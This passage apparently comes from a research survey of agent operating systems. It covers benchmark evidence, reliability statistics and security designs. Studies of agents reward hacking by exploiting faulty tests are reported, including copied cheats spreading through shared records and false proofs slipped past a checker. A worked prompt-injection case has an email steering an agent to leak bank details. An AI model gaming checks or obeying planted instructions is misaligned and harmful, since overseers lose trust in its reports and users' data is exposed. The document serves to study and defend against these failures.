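Another problem is that the best test of UFO2's coordinator used Windows Agent Arena, a benchmark whose tasks apparently need little coordination. Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of the benchmark has no cross-application category, and *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer benchmark, lists Windows Agent Arena as having no cross-application tasks.

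*UFO3* (2025), the successor to UFO2, describes 55 tasks spread over one Windows desktop and four Linux machines. It doesn't compare its system with any outside one, on the grounds that no other agent system could coordinate both kinds of machine. A single agent with remote command-line access to the Linux machines would have been a reasonable comparison for many of the tasks, such as collecting logs or restarting services.

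### AOHP against stock Android

Zhao and colleagues ran the same agent, OpenClaw, on AOHP and on stock Android. This shows the system's effect more clearly than comparing unrelated agents would. They don't name the language model OpenClaw used.

The test consists of 30 tasks in six groups of five, all with real apps. In one task, the agent waits for a text message from a bank and saves the login code in a note. In a simpler one, it deletes a particular file. In a longer one, it extends a calendar meeting to two hours and sets an alarm for 15 minutes before the meeting starts.

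Each task has several checkpoints, so an agent can earn partial credit. OpenClaw's average completion rate was 75.56% on AOHP and 54.44% on stock Android. It fully solved 20 tasks on AOHP and 13 on stock Android. Eleven tasks appear in both totals, which fixes the rest of the table:

| | Solved on stock Android | Not solved on stock Android |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on AOHP | 11 | 9 |
| Not solved on AOHP | 2 | 8 |

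An exact sign test shows how surprising this would be if AOHP made no difference. The test ignores the 19 tasks with the same outcome on both systems, since they favor neither. If the systems were equally good, each of the other 11 tasks would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. Eleven tosses have 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely sequences. Nine heads can occur in 55 ways, ten in 11 ways and eleven in one way. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the probability:

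p = 2 × (55 + 11 + 1) / 2,048 ≈ 0.065

So a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time, slightly above the 5% that researchers usually accept. The result leans toward AOHP but is fragile. If one of the nine tasks had failed on AOHP, the split would have been 8 to 2 and the probability about 11%.

Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the results of agents like OpenClaw vary from run to run. In *MultiVerse*, a benchmark of office and personal tasks, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) found that two runs of the same agent on the same task had different outcomes 21.7% of the time. At that rate, six or seven of AOHP's 30 tasks would have different outcomes in two runs on the same phone. The sign test accounts for this chance variation in the totals, but it can't show which of the nine tasks AOHP really made possible.

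The choice of tasks is a bigger concern than the p-value. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks to test the abilities AOHP is meant to provide, including a group about catching notifications, and they report that the gains were concentrated in tasks of those kinds. The results therefore show that AOHP's additions work, but not how often an ordinary phone user would need them.

The comparison also can't show that the additions have to be part of the operating system. Stock Android already lets an authorized app read notifications, for example. Comparing AOHP with OpenClaw on stock Android with a good set of add-on tools would have been a harder test.

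The savings in time and cost are easier to accept. On the 11 tasks that OpenClaw solved on both systems, the totals were:

| | Stock Android | AOHP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 33.9 minutes | 18.9 minutes | 44% |
| Tokens | 7.10 million | 3.44 million | 52% |
| Requests to the model | 273 | 143 | 48% |
| Tool calls | 233 | 129 | 45% |

Stock Android averaged about 26,000 tokens per request and AOHP about 24,000, so nearly all of the token saving came from making fewer requests. Replacing a series of taps with a direct command would have this effect. But these totals cover a small number of tasks, so one or two long ones could account for much of the difference.

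### LiteCUA on AIOS

*LiteCUA* addresses whether AIOS helps an agent operate a computer, which AIOS's speed tests don't show because they concerned scheduling. AIOS presents the computer to the model as an MCP server, with a structured description of the screen and a short list of permitted actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. LiteCUA's orchestrator plans the work, and separate modules interpret the screen, choose an action and carry it out.

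LiteCUA scored 14.66% on OSWorld's 369 tasks with GPT-4o. AgentStore, the best rival agent, scored 13.55% with the same model, and GPT-4o without any of these frameworks scored 11.21%. LiteCUA's lead over AgentStore is about four tasks, or less than half a standard error, and its lead over plain GPT-4o is about 1.4 standard errors. The results also contain a small error, since the scores for the separate applications add up to 55.11 tasks but the stated total is 54.10.

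LiteCUA solved 11 of the 101 tasks that involved several applications. It solved none of the 47 spreadsheet tasks and none of the 15 email tasks. It did best on tasks in the operating system itself, solving 13 of 24.

LiteCUA has not been tested without AIOS. A developer could do this by giving GPT-4o the same structured screen description and orchestrator in an ordinary program. Until someone does, the result is evidence for that way of presenting a computer to a model, but not for AIOS's kernel.

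### Same model, different software

Several studies from 2026 keep the model fixed and change the software around it. They test the general idea that a better system makes a model more capable, but none of them tests UFO2, AOHP or AIOS.

Some designs change how the model reaches applications. *CUAWright* (2026) describes an agent that tries the command line before using the screen. On 105 desktop tasks from OSWorld 2.0, the agent scored 15.7 points above OpenAI's published result for the same model, GPT-5.5, and cost $6 less per task. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, its lead was 5.2 points. The benchmark gives partial credit, and OpenAI may have tested under somewhat different conditions. Even so, the finding supports UFO2 and AOHP's preference for direct routes.

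Accessibility data also helped some models in Li and colleagues' tests. When they added it to screenshots, Gemini 3 Pro completed 15% of 181 Windows tasks, up from 8%, and Gemini 3 Flash completed 20%, up from 17%. GPT-5.2 completed less than 2% with or without it.

Other studies change the harness and keep the routes much the same. In the largest, Yang and colleagues ran 12 models in a bare loop and in four full agent programs, including OpenClaw. Each combination attempted 396 tasks three times. Each task requires at least two of 35 simulated services, such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe, so the tasks are close to the work a coordinator is meant to do.

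On average, the full programs scored 0.05 percentage points lower than the bare loop. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, reached 70.0% both in the bare loop and in its best full program. Changing the harness changed the outcome in 24.7% of comparisons, only three percentage points more than rerunning the same harness. Most tasks that seemed to need a particular program were therefore tasks that an agent solves on some runs but not others.

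Some large effects are not visible in the average. On tasks where the agent had to ask the user for information, the OpenHands program raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. Both effects appeared in all three runs. In one task that required a fact only the user knew, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the user when it ran in the bare loop, but under OpenClaw it made more than 150 tool calls searching for the fact.

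Every service in the test had functions that the model could call, so the bare loop already had the direct access that UFO2 and AOHP try to provide. The test therefore doesn't quite settle whether agent operating systems help, but it suggests that once a model has such access, a more elaborate program around it adds little on average.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a similar result for coding. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, including mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and the much larger Claude Code. On 447 software repair tasks with four of the models, the average difference between these two harnesses was 0.2 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed about 13% of outcomes, about the same as rerunning the same harness.

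Again, there were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode, the third harness, trailed the others by eight to nine points with one model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. With another model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026), a useful comparison for AOHP's 9 to 2 split, tested one model in two harnesses on 570 cases, with three runs of each. Results differed between the harnesses on 134 cases, with one harness doing better on 75 and the other on 59. This difference is not statistically significant (sign test, p of about 0.2). In the same study, switching from a general harness to one associated with the model's own family raised DeepSeek's success rate by 4.4 points and lowered GLM's by 6.8.

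*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses, using two models, on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most eight points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. AOHP's savings may therefore be a more lasting advantage than its extra solved tasks, if the savings hold up on a wider set of tasks.

### How large would a good test be?

Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of about five points four times in five. AOHP's 30 tasks and the 22 cross-application tasks in OSWorld-W are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

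Repeating the runs also helps. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers need about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends counting how often an agent succeeds at each task over several runs and comparing the counts between two settings. This would separate tasks that OpenClaw can complete only on AOHP from tasks it completed once by luck.

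Repeating the runs does not correct an unfair baseline, however. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A team that knows its own system well and sets up rival systems quickly could unintentionally produce a large difference in scores.

### Does dividing the work help?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, one of them led by a central coordinator as in UFO2. The teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agent. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark.

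The effect depended on the task. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better in relative terms than a single agent. On a planning task from a game, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. A team has to divide its budget among its members and pass information in short messages, which lose detail.

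Errors multiplied by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work, compared with 17.2 when agents worked independently. But teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in results. If the threshold holds more widely, a coordinator would have been more useful to the models of early 2025, which solved about a fifth of the tasks in Windows Agent Arena, than to models that now solve 70%.

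WindowsWorld provides a smaller piece of evidence for the same trend. Li and colleagues ran two models on their own and inside Agent S3, a framework that breaks a task into levels of subtasks. Qwen3-VL-Plus solved one of 181 tasks on its own and 13 inside the framework. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, solved 31 in both setups. The framework also included a second model for locating controls on the screen, which may explain much of Qwen's gain.

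On this evidence, a team of agents is poorly suited to the invoice task, because most of the steps depend on earlier ones. It is better suited to searching five stores for the same pair of shoes, because the searches don't depend on one another.

None of these experiments compares a system that has a coordinator, like the HostAgent, with a single agent that uses the same model and direct functions on the same cross-application tasks. UFO2's developers could run that test by giving a single agent all of UFO2's tools and repeating every task several times.

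The table lists the task-completion tests for each design. It leaves out AgentKernel, whose purpose is security.

| Design | Built? | Test tasks | Baseline | Repeated runs | Outside replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOS | No | None | None | None | Nothing to replicate |
| UFO2 | Yes | 203 Windows tasks, 22 of them cross-application | Five other agents, plus Operator with and without the HostAgent | None reported | None found |
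| AOHP | Yes | 30 phone tasks devised by its designers | The same agent on stock Android | None reported | Unknown |
| AIOS, with LiteCUA | Yes | 369 OSWorld tasks, 101 of them cross-application | Three models alone and three other agents | None reported | Unknown |

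## How reliable is work across several applications?

The best agents of late 2026 do far better than UFO2 or LiteCUA did and complete nearly all ordinary office tasks. But they still fail more than half of the long workflows in one demanding desktop benchmark, and most of those workflows involve several applications.

### What do the benchmarks check?

Most of these benchmarks, like the tests of UFO2, use a script to inspect the state of the computer when the agent stops, rather than relying on the agent's own report. The agent can do the task in any way, as long as the final state is right.

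OSWorld and its corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, check agents' work on desktops this way. AndroidWorld does the same for phones, but few of its 116 tasks involve more than one app. MobileWorld has 201 phone tasks, and more than 60% of them involve multiple apps. In AppWorld, agents control nine simulated apps by writing code, and the checks cover unwanted changes as well as the required ones.

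XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 much longer workflows, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from email, a bank account and an earlier report. About 65% of them require at least two applications or services. New messages can arrive while the agent is working, and the agent can ask a simulated user questions. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. Ordinary code checks most of them, while a language model judges matters such as whether an email suits its context. The model's judgments account for 11.5% of the total score.

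A check can still pass bad work. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the script looks only at the stops, a driving route with the right stops will pass. A check of the final state can also miss harm the agent did while working. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a software project as requested and exposed a secret key that was in one of its files.

### Scores in autumn 2026

The table gives the best published results from August to December 2026.

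| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score | Agent or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser office tasks | 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint | 98% | Three models, including GPT-6 Astra |
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop tasks, mostly in one application | 90.2% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent |
| OSWorld-Pro, coordination tasks | 109 tasks, each in four or more applications | 83.5% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| MultiVerse | 396 tasks, each with two or more simulated services | 70.0% | GPT-6 Astra |
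| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 53.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| OSWorld 2.0, whole tasks | 108 long workflows | 41.7% on modified tasks, otherwise 32.0% | Claude Fable 5.1, Muse Spark 1.3 |

The office result comes from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). The AutomationBench result comes from Anthropic's own measurements, which Vonk reproduced in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026). Yutori copied the official OSWorld-Verified results into its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) on 7 August.

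People scored 72.4% on OSWorld, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks agents. The site calls this an expert baseline, but the participants in the original 2024 study were computer science students who hadn't seen the tasks. The human comparison for OSWorld 2.0 is completion time, and a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task. In a simulation described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged about 40 minutes but didn't finish every task.

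OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. Epoch AI, a research organization, defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average share of checkpoints passed. If an agent passes 26 of a task's 27 equally weighted checkpoints, its partial score for that task is 96%, but its binary accuracy is zero. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score. Binary accuracy is more relevant to the invoice task, because the missing checkpoint could be the supplier's account number.

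Small changes in the test also affect scores. According to Steel.dev, which collects these results, Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for the run in which Fable 5.1 scored 41.7%. Vellum reports that Claude Opus 5 has a strict score of 39.6% in the same Anthropic table. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, ran Opus 5 independently and got 31.4%, a difference of about nine tasks. As of late November, Steel.dev had no results for that month's new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

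The number of applications doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on tasks in four or more applications than on tasks with unusual applications (78.6%) or unfamiliar versions of Linux (68.4%). In June, the same model completed only 20.6% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0. These workflows are longer and often depend on information that the instructions leave out or that changes partway through.

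One task requires the agent to process purchase orders while colleagues send new messages about budgets and suppliers. One agent overwrote a protected row in the spreadsheet. Another kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. Both could operate the applications well enough, but they failed at the coordinator's job of keeping track of what the task required.

### How do errors add up?

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. Small differences per step become very large:

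| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

The last column is realistic, since Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and cannot be repaired, and neither assumption holds for real agents.

Errors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 50 steps each and makes 100 errors, a success rate of 98% per step. If the errors fall at random, about 36 tasks will have none. If the agent instead misunderstands ten tasks and makes ten errors in each, the other 90 will have none.

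OSWorld-Pro shows that current models' failures cluster in the same tasks. Its tasks average 9.2 subgoals, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 52% of whole tasks, but it completed 74.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed fewer subgoals (86.7%) but more whole tasks (77.7%). Its failures were evidently concentrated in fewer tasks, where one early failure can block all the subgoals that follow.

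Recovering from errors also changes the chance of finishing a task. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, an error rate of e per step falls to e(1 − r). With a 98% success rate per step, repairing half the errors raises the chance of completing 50 steps from 36% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. In OSWorld-Pro, about one in ten of Opus 4.8's steps toward a feasible subgoal made no progress. Opus 4.8 took 67 steps per task on average, so it would almost never have finished if every step without progress had made the task fail, but most of these steps only delayed it.

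But the agent must detect an error before it can repair it. A misread invoice total is harder to detect than a click on the wrong menu, which is obvious in the next screenshot. Artificial Analysis found that the best models lost few points, mostly by misreading values on the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, the models tested in June put less than 7% of their effort into recovery and repair. A coordinator could probably gain more by checking figures as they pass between applications than by making each click slightly more accurate.

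### Once, or every time?

A company that processes invoices every day needs an agent that succeeds every time. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability p, the chances over k independent attempts are:

at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

success on every attempt = pᵏ

Researchers usually use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, then for five attempts pass@k is 99.97% and pass^k is 33%. Pass@k is relevant when someone can recognize a good result and discard the rest, as with alternative drafts of a letter, while pass^k is relevant when each attempt is a real payment.

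Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. They can then estimate the chance of k successes out of k as the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimated chance that two attempts both succeed is 60%.

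Testers have to do this for each task and then average the results. Raising the benchmark's overall score to a power gives the wrong answer, because some tasks are much easier than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 46% on VitaBench 2.0 and succeeded on all four attempts at 27% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for the model, the second figure would have been only about 4%. If the model had always succeeded or always failed at each task, that figure would have been 46%.

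For two runs, there is a shortcut. When only one of them succeeds, that task adds half a success to the average, so:

share solved twice = average success rate − half the share of tasks with different outcomes

GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of tasks on average. If its outcomes differed between runs on 21.7% of tasks, MultiVerse's overall rate, it would have solved about 59% of tasks twice in a row.

Headline scores rarely include this information, and companies calculate them differently. On Steel.dev's list for OSWorld 2.0, one score for Claude Opus 5 is an average of five runs, while the score for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results lists a single run for Claude Fable 5.

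A coordinator can improve reliability by retrying a failed subtask, but it first has to detect the failure. If an application agent succeeds 80% of the time and its failures are independent, one retry raises the success rate to 96%. If the agent failed because it misinterpreted the request, a retry will probably fail too.

### OS-SPEAR's 22 agents

*OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, April 2026) tested 22 agents for safety, performance, efficiency and robustness. All of them used models trained to operate phones or computers. The study left out general models such as GPT-5, so the results are mainly about small, open models.

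The performance test used 696 recorded tasks with 6,641 screenshots. At each screenshot, the agent had to choose the next action. The researchers dropped tasks that all three of their smallest agents could complete, then those that none of their three largest agents could handle well enough. The scores depend heavily on this selection, and the six agents used to make it were among the 22 tested.

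AgentCPM-GUI-8B performed best, choosing the right action 84.1% of the time, but it got every action right in only 25.7% of the tasks. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B chose the right action more often than Qwen3-VL-4B (63% against 53%) but completed slightly fewer tasks (11.3% against 11.9%). Wu and colleagues found that agents like OS-Atlas-Pro-7B tend to fail at critical steps, for example by declaring the task finished too early.

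The safety tests measured how often agents chose the right action despite distracting pop-ups, ordinary faults such as a lost connection, and deliberately misleading content. The ordinary faults were the hardest. Only four of the 22 agents responded correctly more than half the time, and the best did so 64% of the time.

The efficiency measure covered time and token use, with each output token counted as three input tokens. Agents that used more time or tokens weren't consistently more accurate. The two most efficient agents, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B, ranked 20th and 15th for safety.

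The robustness test added ten kinds of disturbance to 1,000 screenshots, such as hiding parts of the screen or inserting irrelevant text. A false message that the task was already complete reduced the accuracy of 16 of the 22 agents, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 62.8% to 34.9%. Instructions left over from an unrelated task reduced the accuracy of all 22. A coordinator that passes along everything from a shared record could have the same effect, because the record may include old status messages or instructions from finished subtasks.

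UI-Venus-1.5-8B ranked first overall among the 22 agents, although it completed only 12.6% of the recorded tasks. The overall ranking averages each agent's position on the four tests, so it shows which agent was the most balanced, but not whether any was good enough to use.

### How does a coordinator know that a subtask is finished?

The easiest evidence to get is the application agent's own report, but it is unreliable even with the best models. Artificial Analysis found that agents' reports usually didn't mention what they had lost points for. An agent that misreads a total, for example, hasn't detected any error to report.

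Ordinary code is the best check when the result has a definite form. It can confirm that a file exists, that a total equals the sum of its parts, or that the supplier's number in the payment draft matches the one in the company's records. A benchmark's designers can write such checks in advance because they know the task, but a coordinator would have to create them for each new request. If it misunderstood the request, its checks would contain the same mistake.

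Many systems use a second model as a judge. In UFO2, an EvaluationAgent reviews the screenshots and the record of actions, splits the request into smaller criteria, and answers yes, no or unsure. The agent runs after the work is done, so it is more useful for grading a session than for stopping a bad result from reaching the next application.

Wang and colleagues compared such judges' verdicts with more than 67,000 human labels. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly identified whether a subgoal was complete in 94.1% of cases. A human reviewer working independently agreed with the labels 95.6% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 80 cents per task, and a smaller model reached 91.2% for about five cents.

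The judge was much worse at recognizing a subgoal that couldn't be completed. It scored 61.9 out of 100, compared with 91.6 for people, and it overestimated what was possible. A coordinator with this weakness might keep sending an agent to look for a menu option that doesn't exist. Even at 94.1% per subgoal, the judge would get all of nine subgoals right only 58% of the time if its errors were independent.

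An imperfect judge can still greatly reduce the share of bad results. Suppose application agents complete 900 of 1,000 subtasks correctly, and a judge accepts 95% of the good results and 20% of the bad ones. The coordinator then passes on 855 good results and 20 bad ones, so the share of bad results falls from 10% to about 2%. The coordinator also has to repeat 45 subtasks that were already correct, which wastes work if the subtask is a search but could send money twice if it is a payment.

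This calculation assumes that the judge doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the agent. If both read the same blurry screenshot, both may get the same wrong number. A judge that gets the number from another source, such as the original file, provides more independent evidence.

### What happens when other agents see bad work?

In a team of agents, a bad result can affect more than the next subtask. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test, but its instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

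When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. When the record included a teammate's cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were marked as rejected. The agents could still see a working method in the rejected code.

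The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and nothing was marked as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents had posted warnings about the faulty test. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated.

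The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results can't show how often this would happen among agents that handle invoices.

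These findings suggest changing append-only shared records such as UFO2's blackboard. Because developers need the full record but other agents don't, a coordinator could keep rejected work in a log that people can read and leave it out of what it sends to other agents. It could also start a fresh agent for the next subtask. Nobody has yet tested this combination on office work.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside a controlled experiment. A team of agents worked on mathematical proofs with a shared library that automatically stored every proof the checker accepted. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the checker, and others came across them when searching the library for good techniques. The library had no separate test of whether a proof belonged in it.

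It is less clear how much of the cheating in such cases comes from imitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another group of agents, which shared exploits on a message board. Those agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

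## How would the system handle untrusted text and private data?

Agents can pick up bad instructions from outside the system as well as from one another. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants text in an email, web page or file, and an agent that reads it treats it as an instruction. Some defenses have stopped every attack in a benchmark, but they usually made agents worse at ordinary tasks. AgentOS, AOHP and AgentKernel all include defenses, but none of the three has a published attack success rate.

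### Why a coordinator raises the stakes

If a message misleads an agent that can only read email, the worst result is probably a false summary. The coordinator in the invoice example reads the same message, but it can also open the budget, look up suppliers and draft payments. Anyone who can email the user might therefore be able to influence all of these actions. Liu and colleagues accept that agents need broad access to coordinate work, so they want AgentOS to assess the intent of a request instead of only checking who made it.

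Ordinary permission checks don't help much because, as Zou and colleagues explained when they proposed AgentKernel, the agent is allowed to read the mailbox and send messages no matter who prompted it. The user's request and a stranger's sentence are both just text in the model's context window.

Untrusted text can cause an action the user didn't want, and private data can reach someone who shouldn't have it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual label for each danger. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. For example, a company's own salary records would be labeled trusted and secret, and a public web page would be labeled untrusted and public.

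### One email, from inbox to action

Suppose an unknown supplier emails an invoice and, in the same message, tells the agent to send other suppliers' bank details to an outside address. The mail agent reads the message, so the instruction enters the model's context. The agent then saves a summary in shared memory without recording that a stranger wrote part of it. Days later, another agent retrieves the summary and sends the bank details.

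Two research systems that are not full operating systems also try to break this chain. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, rules the agent cannot override. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which labels data and checks the labels before each tool call.

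| Design | When the agent reads the email | When it saves a note | When it tries to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOS | Scans the text for hostile instructions | Labels notes from untrusted sources | Keeps those notes from triggering sensitive actions, and scans outgoing data for secrets |
| AOHP | Replaces private values with placeholders | Keeps the real values in a vault | Checks where a private value is going and why |
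| AgentKernel | Labels the source and applies several filters | Labels each stored item separately | Checks permissions and limits what the tool can reach |
| SEAgent | Records which tool supplied the text | Keeps the origin of each saved result | Blocks actions that follow a forbidden path |
| FIDES | Hides untrusted text from the planning model | Stores labels with the hidden values | Checks the labels against its policies |

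AOHP focuses on private data. It would hide the bank details from the agent and control where they went, but Zhao and colleagues don't describe a matching label for untrusted text. AOHP might therefore stop the transfer without detecting that a stranger had requested it. The vault would not help if the planted sentence contained an instruction that involved no private data, such as deleting a harmless-looking file.

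### Judging what a text means

AgentOS's main defense is the semantic firewall, part of the Agent Kernel that would examine everything entering or leaving the language model. It would scan emails and retrieved documents for hostile instructions, block any it found and alert the user. It would also search outgoing data for private information such as financial records and passwords for online services.

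Any filter of this kind will miss some attacks and block some harmless text. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails a month, ten of them with planted instructions, and the firewall catches 95% of those ten and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would miss about one attack every two months and block about 100 harmless emails every month. Attackers can also adjust their wording until an attack gets through.

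Liu and colleagues supplement the firewall with a defense from Aura, an experimental phone system that the AgentKernel group described in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Aura labels all data from web pages, other apps and the clipboard as tainted, regardless of its content. If the agent tries to use tainted data in a payment or another sensitive operation, Aura stops and asks the user.

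### Tracking where data came from

Labeling data by its origin and carrying the label along is called taint tracking. Its basic rule is that a result inherits the restrictions of everything used to make it. If one source is untrusted, the result is untrusted. For private data, FIDES can keep a list of permitted readers. When it combines two items, x and y, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

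readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means the people who appear on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a budget, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read an invoice, only Ben and Carla may read a report based on both.

FIDES then applies two policies. An action with serious consequences must not result from untrusted data, and a message may go only to people who are allowed to read its contents. Ordinary code makes both checks, so a persuasive email can't bypass them.

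These policies would stop most useful work if applied crudely, because everything the planning model does after reading a single untrusted email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email's text under a name and shows the planning model only the name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer a narrow question about it. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the answer can't contain a planted instruction. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* traces this arrangement to a 2023 proposal by Willison and notes that another system, CaMeL, uses it too.

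For the invoice task, the second model could extract the total as a number and ordinary code could compare it with the budget, so the planning model would never read the PDF. The number might still be wrong. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text can mislead the second model, for example into returning an empty summary. FIDES protects the choice of actions better than their contents, so the payment draft should take the supplier's account number from the company's records, not from the invoice.

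### A home address and an unknown site

This invented example combines AOHP's placeholders with FIDES's lists of readers. A user wants to know the cost of having shoes delivered to their home, and has agreed to share the address with one particular store.

| Step | What the agent handles | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for a delivery estimate | "home-address-1" | Keeps the real address in the vault, readable only by the user and the store |
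| 2. The agent requests a price from the store | "home-address-1" | Finds the store on the list and inserts the real address as the request leaves |
| 3. The agent needs just the postcode | "postcode-1" | Extracts the postcode inside the vault and gives it the same list of readers |
| 4. An unknown site requests the postcode | "postcode-1" | Finds that the site is not on the list, and refuses or asks the user |

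Step 3 shows why the label has to follow the data. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the full address would let the postcode through. In AOHP, a trusted program extracts details such as the postcode, and returns another placeholder if the result is still private. It can also fill in an approved form directly, so the agent never sees the address. Permission depends on the purpose of a transfer as well as its destination, so permission to use the address for a delivery estimate need not cover marketing.

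The store's answer is harder to label. A price of $6 depends on the address, so under FIDES's rule it inherits the address's restrictions, and the agent could not quote it to another store that offers to match prices. Dropping the label would let the agent quote the price, but that would reveal a little about where the user lives. FIDES also doesn't stop every indirect leak. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about the private data.

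### AgentKernel's mandatory checks

AgentKernel, published by Zou and colleagues in September 2026, treats the agent itself as untrusted. The agent can reach models, tools and stored memory only through three controlled connections, and the checks fall into four groups.

The identity checks establish which agent is acting and who authorized it. AgentKernel holds the agent's secret signing key, so a compromised agent can't give it to anyone else. If the agent delegates work, the new agent can have fewer permissions than its parent but never more.

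AgentKernel first labels each piece of incoming text with its source. It then compares the text with known attack patterns, uses a small language model to check for hostile intent, and examines the conversation for manipulation that builds up over several turns. The quick checks run first, so the slower ones have less to process.

AgentKernel's memory checks work out which sources support each saved item and label it separately. Suppose a session contains a preference stated by the user, a private email and an extract from a web page. Giving the whole session the strictest labels would mark everything in it, including the preference, as both untrusted and secret. Labelling each item separately keeps the preference usable.

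Before an action, AgentKernel calculates what the agent may do:

permissions = what the developer allows ∩ what the operator allows ∩ what the situation allows

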